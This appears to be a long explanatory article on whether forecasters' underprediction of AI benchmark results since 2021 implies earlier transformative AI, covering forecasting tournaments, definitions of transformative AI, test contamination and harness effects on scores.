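# Do underpredicted AI benchmark results mean that transformative AI will also arrive sooner than predicted?

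## What is the argument from missed benchmark forecasts to earlier transformative AI?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did. People who study the subject disagree widely about when it will arrive. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) illustrates the range with two examples. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, thought AI might surpass almost all humans at almost everything within two or three years, while the economist William Nordhaus thought the wait might exceed a century.

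Forecasters also make narrower predictions about the score that the best AI system will reach on a particular test by a particular date. Anyone can check these predictions, usually within a few years. Since 2021 several have turned out too low, some by a wide margin. Some people infer that forecasters are probably also predicting transformative AI too late. That may be right, but scoring well on a test is very different from transforming an economy, and most of the dispute is about how the two are related.

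### How people forecast a test score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. MMLU, for example, consists of multiple-choice questions from sources such as practice papers for graduate admission exams. MATH consists of problems from high-school mathematics contests. These problems are hard enough that computer-science undergraduates scored between 40% and 90% on them, as the forecaster Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Kelsey Piper reported on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

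Most benchmarks report the percentage of tasks that a system gets right, but some use other scales. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, built RE-Bench out of seven open-ended machine-learning problems. A system scores 0 if it does no better than the code it starts with, 1 if it matches a strong human solution, and above 1 if it beats that solution. METR also reports a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

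According to *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, benchmark designers' choice of tasks stretches some parts of the percentage scale and compresses others, so ten points gained early may represent a different amount of progress from ten points gained late. A forecast that was 20 points too low was therefore not necessarily twice as wrong as one that was 10 points too low. Forecasts of transformative AI are about dates, so a miss in points has no bearing on them until someone converts it into months or years.

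A probabilistic forecast assigns probabilities to the possible outcomes, and forecasters usually summarise it with a few percentiles. In January 2026, Cotra forecast on Planned Obsolescence the longest 50% time horizon that METR would have reported by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, meaning she thought the figure was as likely to be above 24 hours as below. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was around 40, so she gave about a one in five chance to anything over 40.

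A forecasting question is resolved when the actual outcome settles it, but some questions can't be resolved. A survey by the forecasting project AI Digest asked whether OpenAI would raise its own rating of the risk that its models could manipulate people, but OpenAI dropped that category from its framework, so the question had no answer. Other outcomes can't be measured well. According to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was this wide because METR's test suite contained few tasks long enough to find the model's limit.

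How much a missed forecast tells us depends on where the outcome fell in the forecast distribution. Good forecasters should see outcomes arrive sooner or higher than their median half the time, so a single underprediction of this kind tells us almost nothing. An outcome above the 95th percentile should happen only one time in twenty, so a few of those are a real sign that something is wrong with the forecasts. The machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of MATH and MMLU scores in 2021, and the first results fell in the far right tail, as he recalled in *AI Forecasting* (2023). He made his own forecasts the next year, and the outcomes fell at his 41st percentile for MATH and his 66th for MMLU, which is about what one would hope for.

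Many small misses in one direction can also be informative. If ten independent outcomes all land above the median, the chance of this happening by luck is 1 in 1,024. But benchmark questions are far from independent. One strong new model can raise the best score in mathematics, coding and computer use in the same week, so ten misses may amount to only one or two surprises.

### What counts as transformative

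The usual definition of "transformative AI" comes from Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety work. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The term refers to an effect on the world, unlike "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which refers to what a system can do. Open Philanthropy later reported that most people misunderstood the definition, perhaps because of talk of a "fourth industrial revolution". According to *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI*, some writers use the term for a change on the scale of electricity and others for something much more drastic.

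To get a question that can resolve, forecasters replace the definition with something countable. Three kinds of replacement are common.

One threshold for transformative AI is US GDP growth above 5% a year. Ege Erdil, an economics and forecasting researcher formerly at the research organisation Epoch AI, has a median forecast of 2055 to 2060 for reaching it, according to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*.

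Forecasts of transformative AI differ in the range of jobs that AI must be able to do. *AI Timelines*, a written dialogue from 2023, gives participants' medians for when AI could replace 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked at OpenAI, said 4 years, Cotra said 13 and Erdil said 40. (By April 2025 Erdil's median for full automation of remote work had fallen to about 20 years.) Expert surveys use a different threshold, "high-level machine intelligence", which requires machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers and seems to include physical work.

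**The automation of AI research.** Cotra's test is to imagine that the leading AI company fires its entire technical staff. If its progress would slow by less than 25%, AI has nearly automated the research. In January 2026 she gave a 10% chance that AI would reach this point by the end of the year. People care about this variant because automated researchers might build better AI systems, which would do better research, and so on, with the rest of the economy being automated later.

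The choice among these definitions matters because the benchmarks are more relevant to some than to others. A single company could automate AI research without the rest of the economy adopting AI, and the work looks a fair amount like the coding and machine-learning problems in existing tests. Growth above 5% requires that AI be useful in much of the economy and that businesses actually use it. A surprising coding score is therefore decent evidence about the automation of AI research but rather weak evidence about fast growth. Erdil, for example, gives a median of about 20 years for remote work and 30 to 35 for fast growth. Two people who quote different dates for "transformative AI" may be answering different questions, so they don't necessarily disagree.

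### The six steps

Written out in full, the argument goes:

1. Forecasters underpredicted benchmark scores.
2. The scores reflect real ability.
3. That ability amounts to job-level competence, meaning the ability to do a whole job to an employer's standard, including its unclear, long and interdependent parts.
4. Employers and customers deploy that competence.
5. Deployment transforms the economy.
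6. Forecasts of transformative AI contain the same error as the benchmark forecasts.

Therefore transformative AI will probably arrive sooner than those forecasts imply.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. The underprediction may not be general, since Cotra has written that for 2025 she overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark she forecast. A model may have scored well because the test questions leaked into its training data, or because its developer trained it on very similar ones. The ability may be real but narrow. Epoch AI noted that the problems in RE-Bench are "clean", with quick feedback and little going on in parallel, whereas real AI research involves millions of lines of code. AI systems might be able to do the work, but firms might take fifteen years to reorganise around them. Or firms might adopt them quickly but growth might barely increase, because the work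 that AI can't do becomes the bottleneck.

Step 6 is of a different kind, since it concerns what went on in the forecasters' heads, and it can fail even if everything before it is true. Suppose two people in 2025 both predicted transformative AI for 2045. One of them drew a line through benchmark scores and saw it reach the necessary level after 20 years. The other expected AI to top all the benchmarks within 3 years and thought the remaining obstacles would take another 17. Now suppose scores rise half again as fast as both of them assumed. The first person's 20 years shrink to about 13. The second person's 3 years shrink to 2, and the total goes from 20 to 19. Both made the same mistake about benchmarks and published the same date, yet one should move it by seven years and the other by one. (The numbers are invented, but Erdil is a real forecaster of roughly the second type.)

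If each of the argument's six steps had an 85% chance of holding given the ones before it, all six would hold about 38% of the time. A defender can reply, I think correctly, that the steps can hold partially. A surprise in benchmark scores can be some evidence about job-level competence even if the scores measure it imperfectly. But this changes the conclusion from "the forecasts are too late" to "the forecasts should move earlier by some amount", and the amount could be small. If a step fails, the benchmark misses give no reason to change one's previous forecast, but the failure doesn't show that transformative AI is far away.

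### Where forecasters stand

Cotra takes the misses seriously. By early March 2026, less than two months after she published her 24-hour median, she considered it much too low and guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by December. Other forecasters had told her that her 10% probability for automated AI research seemed a bit high. After the new results, she thought 10% was about right again and wrote that she could no longer see a solid trend that would rule the event out. The miss affected her view of automated AI research mainly by removing a reason for doubt.

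In August, in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she judged that AI was reaching the milestones she had listed in January roughly 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. She nevertheless declined to raise her odds on the extreme outcomes "mechanically". One of her reasons was that she had picked the milestones partly because they were easy to specify, and tasks that are easy to specify are also easier for AI systems. This is a problem for anyone who makes the argument, because the milestones that forecasters can score are tilted toward what AI does well.

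Others accept that benchmark progress is fast and still expect transformative AI to take decades. Epoch AI explains this by contrasting Erdil with Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated AI research sets off very rapid progress. Lifland's median for AGI was around 2031 at the time of the exchange that Epoch cites. Epoch attributes their disagreement mainly to how far each trusts benchmarks as a proxy for progress toward AI that can do everything people do, rather than to how fast each expects scores to rise. If so, high scores would strengthen Lifland's case but barely change Erdil's view. In the AI Digest survey, however, respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence after 2030 tended to forecast lower scores than those who expected it sooner, so for some people, expectations about benchmarks and timelines are connected.

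Erdil bases his own forecast on NVIDIA's revenue because, he says, no benchmark measures the ability to automate remote work, and most AI companies use NVIDIA's chips. He uses wages to estimate the revenue that would correspond to full automation. Jobs that people can do from home pay about $7.4 trillion a year in the United States. He multiplies this by four to cover the whole world, which gives $30 trillion, then reduces it to $20 trillion because poorer countries have fewer such jobs. If NVIDIA's revenue kept growing exponentially, it would reach that level in seven or eight years. But growth this fast usually slows. The revenue of internet companies doubled every year in the 1990s but has doubled at most twice since 2000 in real terms. Erdil therefore assumes that the growth rate falls by about 30% with each doubling, which gives a median of around 20 years until full automation and a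 30% chance that it happens within 10.

He adds that a multi-decade forecast does not depend on the exact size of the slowdown, which is too strong. Getting from NVIDIA's revenue at the time to $20 trillion takes seven or eight doublings. If the growth rate fell by 10% per doubling, eight years would become eleven or twelve, which is not multi-decade. His conclusion needs a fairly steep slowdown, which is a claim about the economy that no benchmark result will settle.

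The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel observed in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that AI models are becoming more impressive at the rate predicted by people who expect AGI soon, but more useful at the rate predicted by people who expect it late (Patel, 2025). He made the remark while defending moving the goalposts for AI. He wrote that if someone had shown him Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of all knowledge work. It couldn't, so he concluded that his old idea of what such work requires had been too simple.

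Patel rejects slow adoption as the explanation, though people sometimes read the remark that way. He argues that a true equivalent of a human worker would spread through firms faster than new employees do, so if AI isn't spreading, it must lack something, which he thinks is the ability to learn on the job. Of the six steps, he objects to step 3 and largely accepts step 4. He still expects AGI, which he defines as the ability to automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs, within a decade or two.

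Epoch AI largely agreed with the remark but raised revenue as a possible counterexample. The combined run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reached about $30 billion at the end of 2025, well above what even bullish forecasters had expected. Patel would presumably reply that knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, roughly a thousand times as much. But Epoch estimates that the run rate had grown about 4.8-fold in a year, and at that pace a thousandfold gap would close in under five years. Erdil's history of the internet companies gives reason to doubt that this pace will last.

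## By how much did forecasters underpredict benchmark results?

The evidence for the first step comes from a few forecasting exercises. Steinhardt's research group ran the earliest in August 2021 on Hypermind, a platform that pays professional forecasters for accurate probabilities. Forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would have reached on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The benchmarks were MATH, MMLU and two vision tests. In Something Something v2, a system has to recognise actions in short videos, and in adversarial CIFAR-10, it has to recognise small images whose pixels someone has altered to mislead it.

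When the contest opened, the best MATH score was 6.9%. The forecasters' central estimate for June 2022 was 12.7%, and many of them considered anything above 20% extremely unlikely, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). The actual best score was 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1% and the result was about 68%, also far out in the tail of their distribution. Their vision forecasts were more accurate. Systems improved somewhat faster than expected on the videos and somewhat more slowly on the altered images, but the forecasters had given both results some real probability.

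Steinhardt was surprised that forecasters predicted a MATH score above 50% by June 2025, and he thought their forecasts were, if anything, too optimistic. Google's Minerva model reached roughly that score three years early.

This number depends heavily on one publication date, though. Google published Minerva on the day the 2022 question resolved, and the previous record was about 7%. If Google had published it a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high, even though the forecasters would have understood AI no differently. The forecast for 2025 is a fairer test because it doesn't depend on one publication date, and it was still far too low. The best score by the start of that year was 94.8%, according to Metaculus' *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021).

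More careful forecasters also underpredicted progress. Steinhardt paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good track record and an interest in AI, about $2,500 for a separate forecast of MATH scores in 2026. Minerva's score in 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of their distribution for 2026.

After Minerva, forecasts of these two benchmarks improved. Steinhardt's forecasts for June 2023 were a little high on MATH and somewhat low on MMLU. Forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, were a bit more optimistic, and he judged that they had done slightly better. But their forecast for MATH was also too high. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* shows a median of 76.3% for June 2023, and the result of 69.6% was below even their 25th percentile. (People can revise their Metaculus forecasts until a question closes, so this may differ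 from what they expected a year ahead.) Hypermind's forecasters did reasonably well on MATH but were far too low on MMLU for the second year running, even though they had a month longer than Steinhardt and could read his published reasoning.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that machine-learning researchers became better calibrated in the second year, while superforecasters (people with a verified record of unusually accurate short-run forecasts) continued to underestimate progress. Two benchmarks are weak evidence for that conclusion, but a much larger tournament in 2022 gives it some support.

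### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and subject experts, and 38 of its questions had resolved by mid-2025, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Four of the resolved questions concerned AI test results. Three were about MATH, MMLU, and QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension on long passages. The fourth was about the year in which an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached gold-level performance in July 2025.

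The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the outcomes:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

An event with a 25% probability is not very surprising, so the experts' forecasts on the first three tests would hardly look odd individually. If the four results were independent, the chance of all of them would be about 1 in 500 on the experts' numbers and 1 in 30,000 on the superforecasters'. But they weren't independent, because better language models helped with all four. If the results always occurred together, the chance of all four would equal the chance of the least likely one, which is 8.6% for the experts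 and 2.3% for the superforecasters. The actual probability is somewhere between these extremes. This is strong evidence that the superforecasters were too pessimistic, and weaker evidence that the experts were.

Some of the superforecasters' error on MATH came from not knowing about Minerva's recent result. In the first stage of the tournament, around July 2022, their 95th percentile for the best score in 2024 was 55%, barely above that result. They raised their forecasts a lot in the final stage. Steinhardt thought they might have run out of time in the first stage, and that some experts may have looked better mainly because they had heard about Minerva.

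Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts had nearly identical accuracy, and both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. In the same tournament, both groups were too pessimistic about AI tests but much too optimistic about climate technology, where the experts' errors were larger. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million.

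### The record since 2025

The institute now surveys a standing panel every month. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the panel has 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. The institute also surveys superforecasters and members of the public for comparison.

In November and December 2025, the panel forecast the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then scored 33%, reaching the 2030 forecast almost immediately. Because the question is about the best score, it can't resolve below 33%.

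But the set contains only 15 problems, as a reader of the institute's report pointed out. The forecast of 14% amounts to about two problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had together solved three, though none had solved more than one. With so few problems, a score of 33% is statistically compatible with an underlying success rate from about 15% to 58%. The forecast was clearly too low, but it's hard to tell how much more capable GPT-5.2 was than the experts had expected.

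In spring 2026 the panel forecast the record for METR's 80% time horizon at the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). That result was above the public's median and less than 20 minutes below the experts', with more than seven months left in the year.

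METR published new measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week and that this length was doubling every 3.6 months. Faisal doesn't give the success rate, and METR's best-known figures are for 50%, so the report doesn't settle the panel's question, but it does make an underprediction very likely. If the 80% horizon had also doubled every 3.6 months from May, it would have passed 3.5 hours within three weeks and reached about ten hours by 20 November. This estimate is rough because METR also added longer tasks to its suite.

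### The forecast that was too fast

Some forecasters overpredicted progress. *AI 2027*, the scenario that Lifland co-wrote, contains dated numerical predictions. AI Futures Project, the organisation behind the scenario, graded those for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It compared the actual pace of progress on each prediction with the predicted pace, and found that progress overall was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted.

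The worst miss was on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from software projects. The scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. METR's 80% horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the project's forecasting model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve that the project first published, which contained an error. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than the scenario predicted, while AI sped up AI software research less than predicted. The authors attribute that shortfall mainly to having overestimated the speed-up that existed when they started.

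The overall figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the authors averaged within categories first and got between 0.58 and 0.66. Counting each prediction equally gives a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84. The AI Futures Project repeated the exercise in August 2026 and got 0.7 to 0.9, but it had dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the one for SWE-bench, so some of the apparent increase comes from the change of method.

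Progress slower than in *AI 2027* also doesn't necessarily mean that Lifland overpredicted, because *AI 2027* was a scenario and his own median was later. The project's model at the time gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, while he said 2030.

Still, *AI 2027* can be compared with the expert panel because both used METR's 80% horizon. A central trajectory at the scenario's speed reaches about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. The panel's experts predicted 3.4 hours, a 35-fold difference. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon of one working week turned out to be an 80% figure, it would be only a third of what the scenario implied but more than ten times what the panel expected. A single bias shared by all AI forecasters couldn't produce errors in opposite directions.

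Evidence from late 2026 doesn't settle whose forecast was closer. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses OpenAI's data on its staff's use of AI to argue that the 80% horizon on real work grew much more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* implies. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and concluded that the company's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. In the *AI 2027* scenario, AI speeds up AI research by a factor of 1.9 at the end of 2026. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), therefore estimates that actual progress is several months ahead of the scenario. He adds that METR's own team hadn't expected much acceleration.

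His comparison is rough, since METR measured how fast models improve from all causes and the scenario's number covers only AI's contribution. METR attributes around 80% of the acceleration to AI, though this estimate is very uncertain. METR also warned that its measure covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the gain. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

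### Why the forecasts were too low

Sometimes forecasters ignored a trend, or even results that were already public. In July 2022, Steinhardt pointed out that Hypermind's median forecast for MMLU in 2023 was 72.5%, although combining two published methods should already have given 74.2%. The median benchmark forecasts in the 2025 AI Digest survey were mostly close, with one large miss of 20 points on the hacking benchmark Cybench. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* attributes this miss partly to respondents who reasoned that the test looked hard instead of extending the existing trend.

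In the tournament, extrapolating the current trend did at least as well as individual forecasters across all 38 questions. Many of the questions concerned things that change slowly or rare events that didn't happen, so this result reflects less badly on the forecasters than it might seem to. On MATH in 2021, there was hardly any trend to extrapolate, because researchers had tried only a few models and nearly all the scores were very low. A forecaster could instead have looked at what usually happens after researchers release a new benchmark. For example, accuracy on LAMBADA, an earlier language test, rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year.

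Straight-line forecasts are misleading because benchmark scores follow a curve. Suppose the ratio of problems solved to problems failed doubles every few months. A score of 5% then becomes 10%, 17%, 30%, 46% and 63%. Anyone who extends a line through the first two scores will expect 30% when the system gets 63%, even though the doubling time stayed the same. Over a longer period, the scores form an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at first, then steep, then flat again near the top.

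For MATH, this explains only part of the miss. Between August 2021 and January 2025, the ratio of solved to failed problems grew roughly 250-fold. If it had grown at a constant rate, the score in June 2022 would have been about 23%, which is 10 points above the forecast. The actual score was nearly 38 points above the forecast. Most of the rest was a sudden jump, which no smooth curve would have predicted. Similar jumps have happened since. Before the jump on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, the best score rose only from 0% in 2020 to 5% in 2024, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* notes that many people took this to mean that real progress would take years. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o3 raised the record from 2% to 25% within months of the benchmark's release.

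Questions about the best score so far are also asymmetric, because a record can't fall. When the record was 6.9%, a forecast of 12.7% could be at most 6 points too high, but it could be 87 points too low. Benchmark designers tend to build tests that current systems fail, so forecasters usually start from low scores, where large misses can only be underpredictions. Even well-calibrated forecasters would therefore make large underpredictions more often than large overpredictions, but outcomes wouldn't exceed their 95th percentile so often.

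On some questions, Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter, so they had to express more confidence than they felt. Lifland, who took part, later guessed that without the limit, the MMLU result would have had a 40% chance of landing inside his 90% interval. He thought the MATH result would very probably still have been above his 95th percentile. Samotsvety used a tool with no such limit and still missed, so the software explains some of the MMLU miss but little of the MATH one.

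Forecasters outside the AI companies also learn of results late. One participant in both Hypermind and the tournament knew GPT-4's MMLU score many months before the public did, so they did not forecast on that question. The other participants were trying to predict a score that GPT-4 had already achieved.

### How many separate surprises were there?

The dozen missed forecasts reflect perhaps three or four separate surprises, all about what language models can do in mathematics, exams and code. Hypermind's forecasters, Samotsvety, Metaculus and the tournament's participants all forecast results on MATH, and a single model produced the surprise in 2022. Olympiad gold is also a result in competition mathematics. MMLU and QuALITY both test answering questions about text, and LiveCodeBench Pro and METR's tasks both consist largely of programming. In the 2021 contest, forecasters were too optimistic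 about the benchmark least like these, the one with altered images.

This evidence shows that superforecasters underestimated language models on tests between 2021 and 2025, and that the panel's median expert was probably still doing so in 2026. There is much less evidence on specialists' forecasts, and almost none on questions that aren't about tests. The tournament's next batch of questions, which resolves in 2030, includes some of that kind, such as labour-force participation in rich countries and the share of software and information services in US GDP.

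## Could leaked test questions and faulty tests explain the surprise?

A benchmark score can rise without the system improving at what the test is supposed to measure. If that is why scores beat the forecasts, the forecasters may have judged AI's abilities correctly and been wrong only about the scores companies would report. Their misses would then not be evidence about when transformative AI will arrive.

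When benchmark scores are surprisingly high, people usually suspect contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. Developers train language models on enormous amounts of text from the internet, where many benchmarks are published. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists other ways questions can enter the training data, such as blog posts that reproduce them with worked solutions, and developers who include them on purpose. Many developers search their data for long strings of matching text and delete what they find, but this misses paraphrased questions.

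### How much would a model have to memorise?

Suppose a model has memorised the answers to a share c of the questions and can solve a share s of the others. It gets all the memorised ones right, so its observed score is c + (1 − c)s.

Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* reports that forecasters expected a score of 12.7% on MATH in June 2022, and the result was 50.3%. If they were right about the model's real ability, Google's Minerva model would have had to memorise about 43% of the test (0.376 / 0.873), or more than 2,100 of the 5,000 questions, to reach that score. On MMLU, where the forecast was 57.1% and the result about 68%, memorising a quarter of the test would have been enough.

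The formula assumes that the memorised questions are as hard as the rest. If a model memorised mostly easy questions, which it could have solved anyway, it would need to memorise more of them to reach the same score.

A model can also see a question in training without remembering the answer. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured how much exposure helps in a controlled experiment. Singh built 2,048 small programming tasks with four possible answers each, and made the right answer depend on a private fact that couldn't be worked out from the task. Singh then trained two copies of a model, each on the facts for a different half of the tasks, and compared them on the same tasks. Copies that lacked the fact scored about 25%, the same as guessing. Copies that had seen it scored only 3.2 to 10.7 points higher, even though the training data repeated each record 32 times. Most of the gain remained when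 Singh reworded the tasks. The models tested were fairly small, and larger ones tend to memorise more, so these figures can't be used to correct benchmark scores in general.

In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), Google's researchers checked whether their own model, Minerva, had memorised test problems. They searched the mathematical web pages in its training data for 100 problems it had solved very consistently, read the 250 closest matches, and found none of the problems. When they changed the wording or the numbers in 20 problems, Minerva was not clearly less accurate than on the originals. They also compared Minerva's solutions with the official ones and found near-copies for 160 of the 5,000 questions. If Minerva had memorised those 160 and nothing else, its score on the remaining questions would have been 48.7%.

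Google was checking its own model, and 20 problems is a small sample. The researchers also ran these checks on a medium-sized Minerva that scored 43.4%, not on the largest version, which set the record. Still, 3% of the test is far less than 43%.

### Twin tests and fresh questions

Outsiders can rarely search a company's training data, so they look for signs of memorisation in a model's scores. One method is to write new questions of the same kind and difficulty as those in a public test. A model that has learnt the skill should do about equally well on both sets.

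Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) wrote a new test to match GSM8K, a public set of arithmetic word problems, and described it in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Their annotators looked at three GSM8K problems at a time and wrote new ones that took the same number of steps. Other annotators solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded any on which the answers differed. They kept 1,205 of 2,108 problems and named the set GSM1k. People who were offered a reward for spotting the one new problem in a group of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. In a timed test, people solved slightly more of the new problems than of the old ones.

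The most affected models scored about 8 points lower on GSM1k. Phi and Mistral models scored lower at almost every size, while GPT-4, Claude and Gemini showed little or no drop. Even Phi-2, which lost 6 points, solved over half the new problems.

GSM8K may still have been in the leading companies' training data. By the formula, a model that can solve 95% of a test without memorising answers gains only 2 points from memorising 40% of it, so it would score only slightly lower on a twin test. But the same arithmetic means that the leading models' scores were close to what they could have achieved without memorisation.

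The gaps have been larger for other twins. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a twin of a question-answering benchmark. Some of the 20 models tested scored as much as 16 points higher on the public version than on the twin.

A second method is to test models on questions written after they were trained. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) runs models on mathematics contests as soon as the problems come out. It concludes that most leading models had been trained on the 2024 edition of AIME, an American contest whose problems were already online, and that scores on it were often 10 to 20 points too high.

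Designers can also publish part of a benchmark and keep the rest private. *GIM* (2026) tested 47 model configurations on both parts. Scores on the two parts correlated at about 0.97, and no model did unusually well on the public part. On *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a benchmark of how well models use software tools, models scored between 0.8 points lower and 9.6 points higher on the public half, and OpenAI's models averaged 8.4 points higher. Its designers don't treat this as proof of memorisation. Nearly every model did better on the public half, so that half may be easier.

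The most direct evidence of leaked test questions is that some models can reproduce them. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public base models, which have learnt only to continue text. Each model received a few solved examples and a test question, and could keep generating text after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other questions from the same test with their answers, sometimes in the original order. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 80% of GSM8K. Its HumanEval output even included a spelling mistake from one of the original problems. DeepSeek's model reproduced 9% of HumanEval and under 1% of GSM8K.

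The researchers then recalculated every score with the recited questions marked wrong. ERNIE's average score over 20 benchmarks dropped by 16.6 points, taking it from first place to last. Xiaomi's model lost 5.0 points on average, and the other two lost about 1.5 each.

This correction probably lowers scores too much, because a model that can recite a question may also be able to solve it. ERNIE's GSM8K score fell from 91% to 17%, but the corrected score counts only correct answers to the 20% of questions it didn't recite. It got about 86% of those right, compared with about 92% of the ones it recited. Either it had also memorised the questions it didn't recite, or most of its score was genuine. None of the four models recited any question from a 500-question version of MATH.

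### Other ways to get a better number

A developer can train for a test without showing the model any of its questions, for example by writing thousands of similar ones. Zhang and colleagues suspected something like this in a model that did much worse on GSM1k but showed little sign of having seen GSM8K's text. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* looked for it in newer models, using 89 programming tasks and a version of each with altered requirements or starting code. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of the drop may be because the altered tasks are harder.

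Companies can also choose which result to publish. *NitiBench+* (2026) cites an audit of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers. The audit found that companies had tested dozens of private versions and published the best result. When scores are noisy, the highest of several dozen is partly due to luck.

Scores also depend on the harness, the software that passes the task to the model and controls what it can remember and do. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games whose rules and goals the player has to work out without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness, where it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. On the same games, it scored 99.9% in a harness that kept its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. The choice of harness affected the score more than how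 long the model reasoned. With reasoning turned off, Astra scored 96.7% in the second harness and 35.2% in the standard one.

People soon compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the 7.8% came from the standard harness, so the fair comparison was with 62.7%. OpenAI had already reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that Sol scored about three times as high with similar settings.

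Both Astra scores are accurate. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare companies' models on equal terms, and the other harness to see what a model can do with the tools its developer built for it. But someone who correctly predicted one score and was judged by the other would appear to have missed by 37 points, even though the model was the same.

The MATH result of 2022 involved a milder version of this problem. Minerva answered each question 64 times and submitted its most common answer. With one answer per question it scored 33.6%, so voting accounted for nearly half of its margin over the forecast. Voting is legitimate, but forecasters may not have had it in mind, and their forecast would still have been much too low without it.

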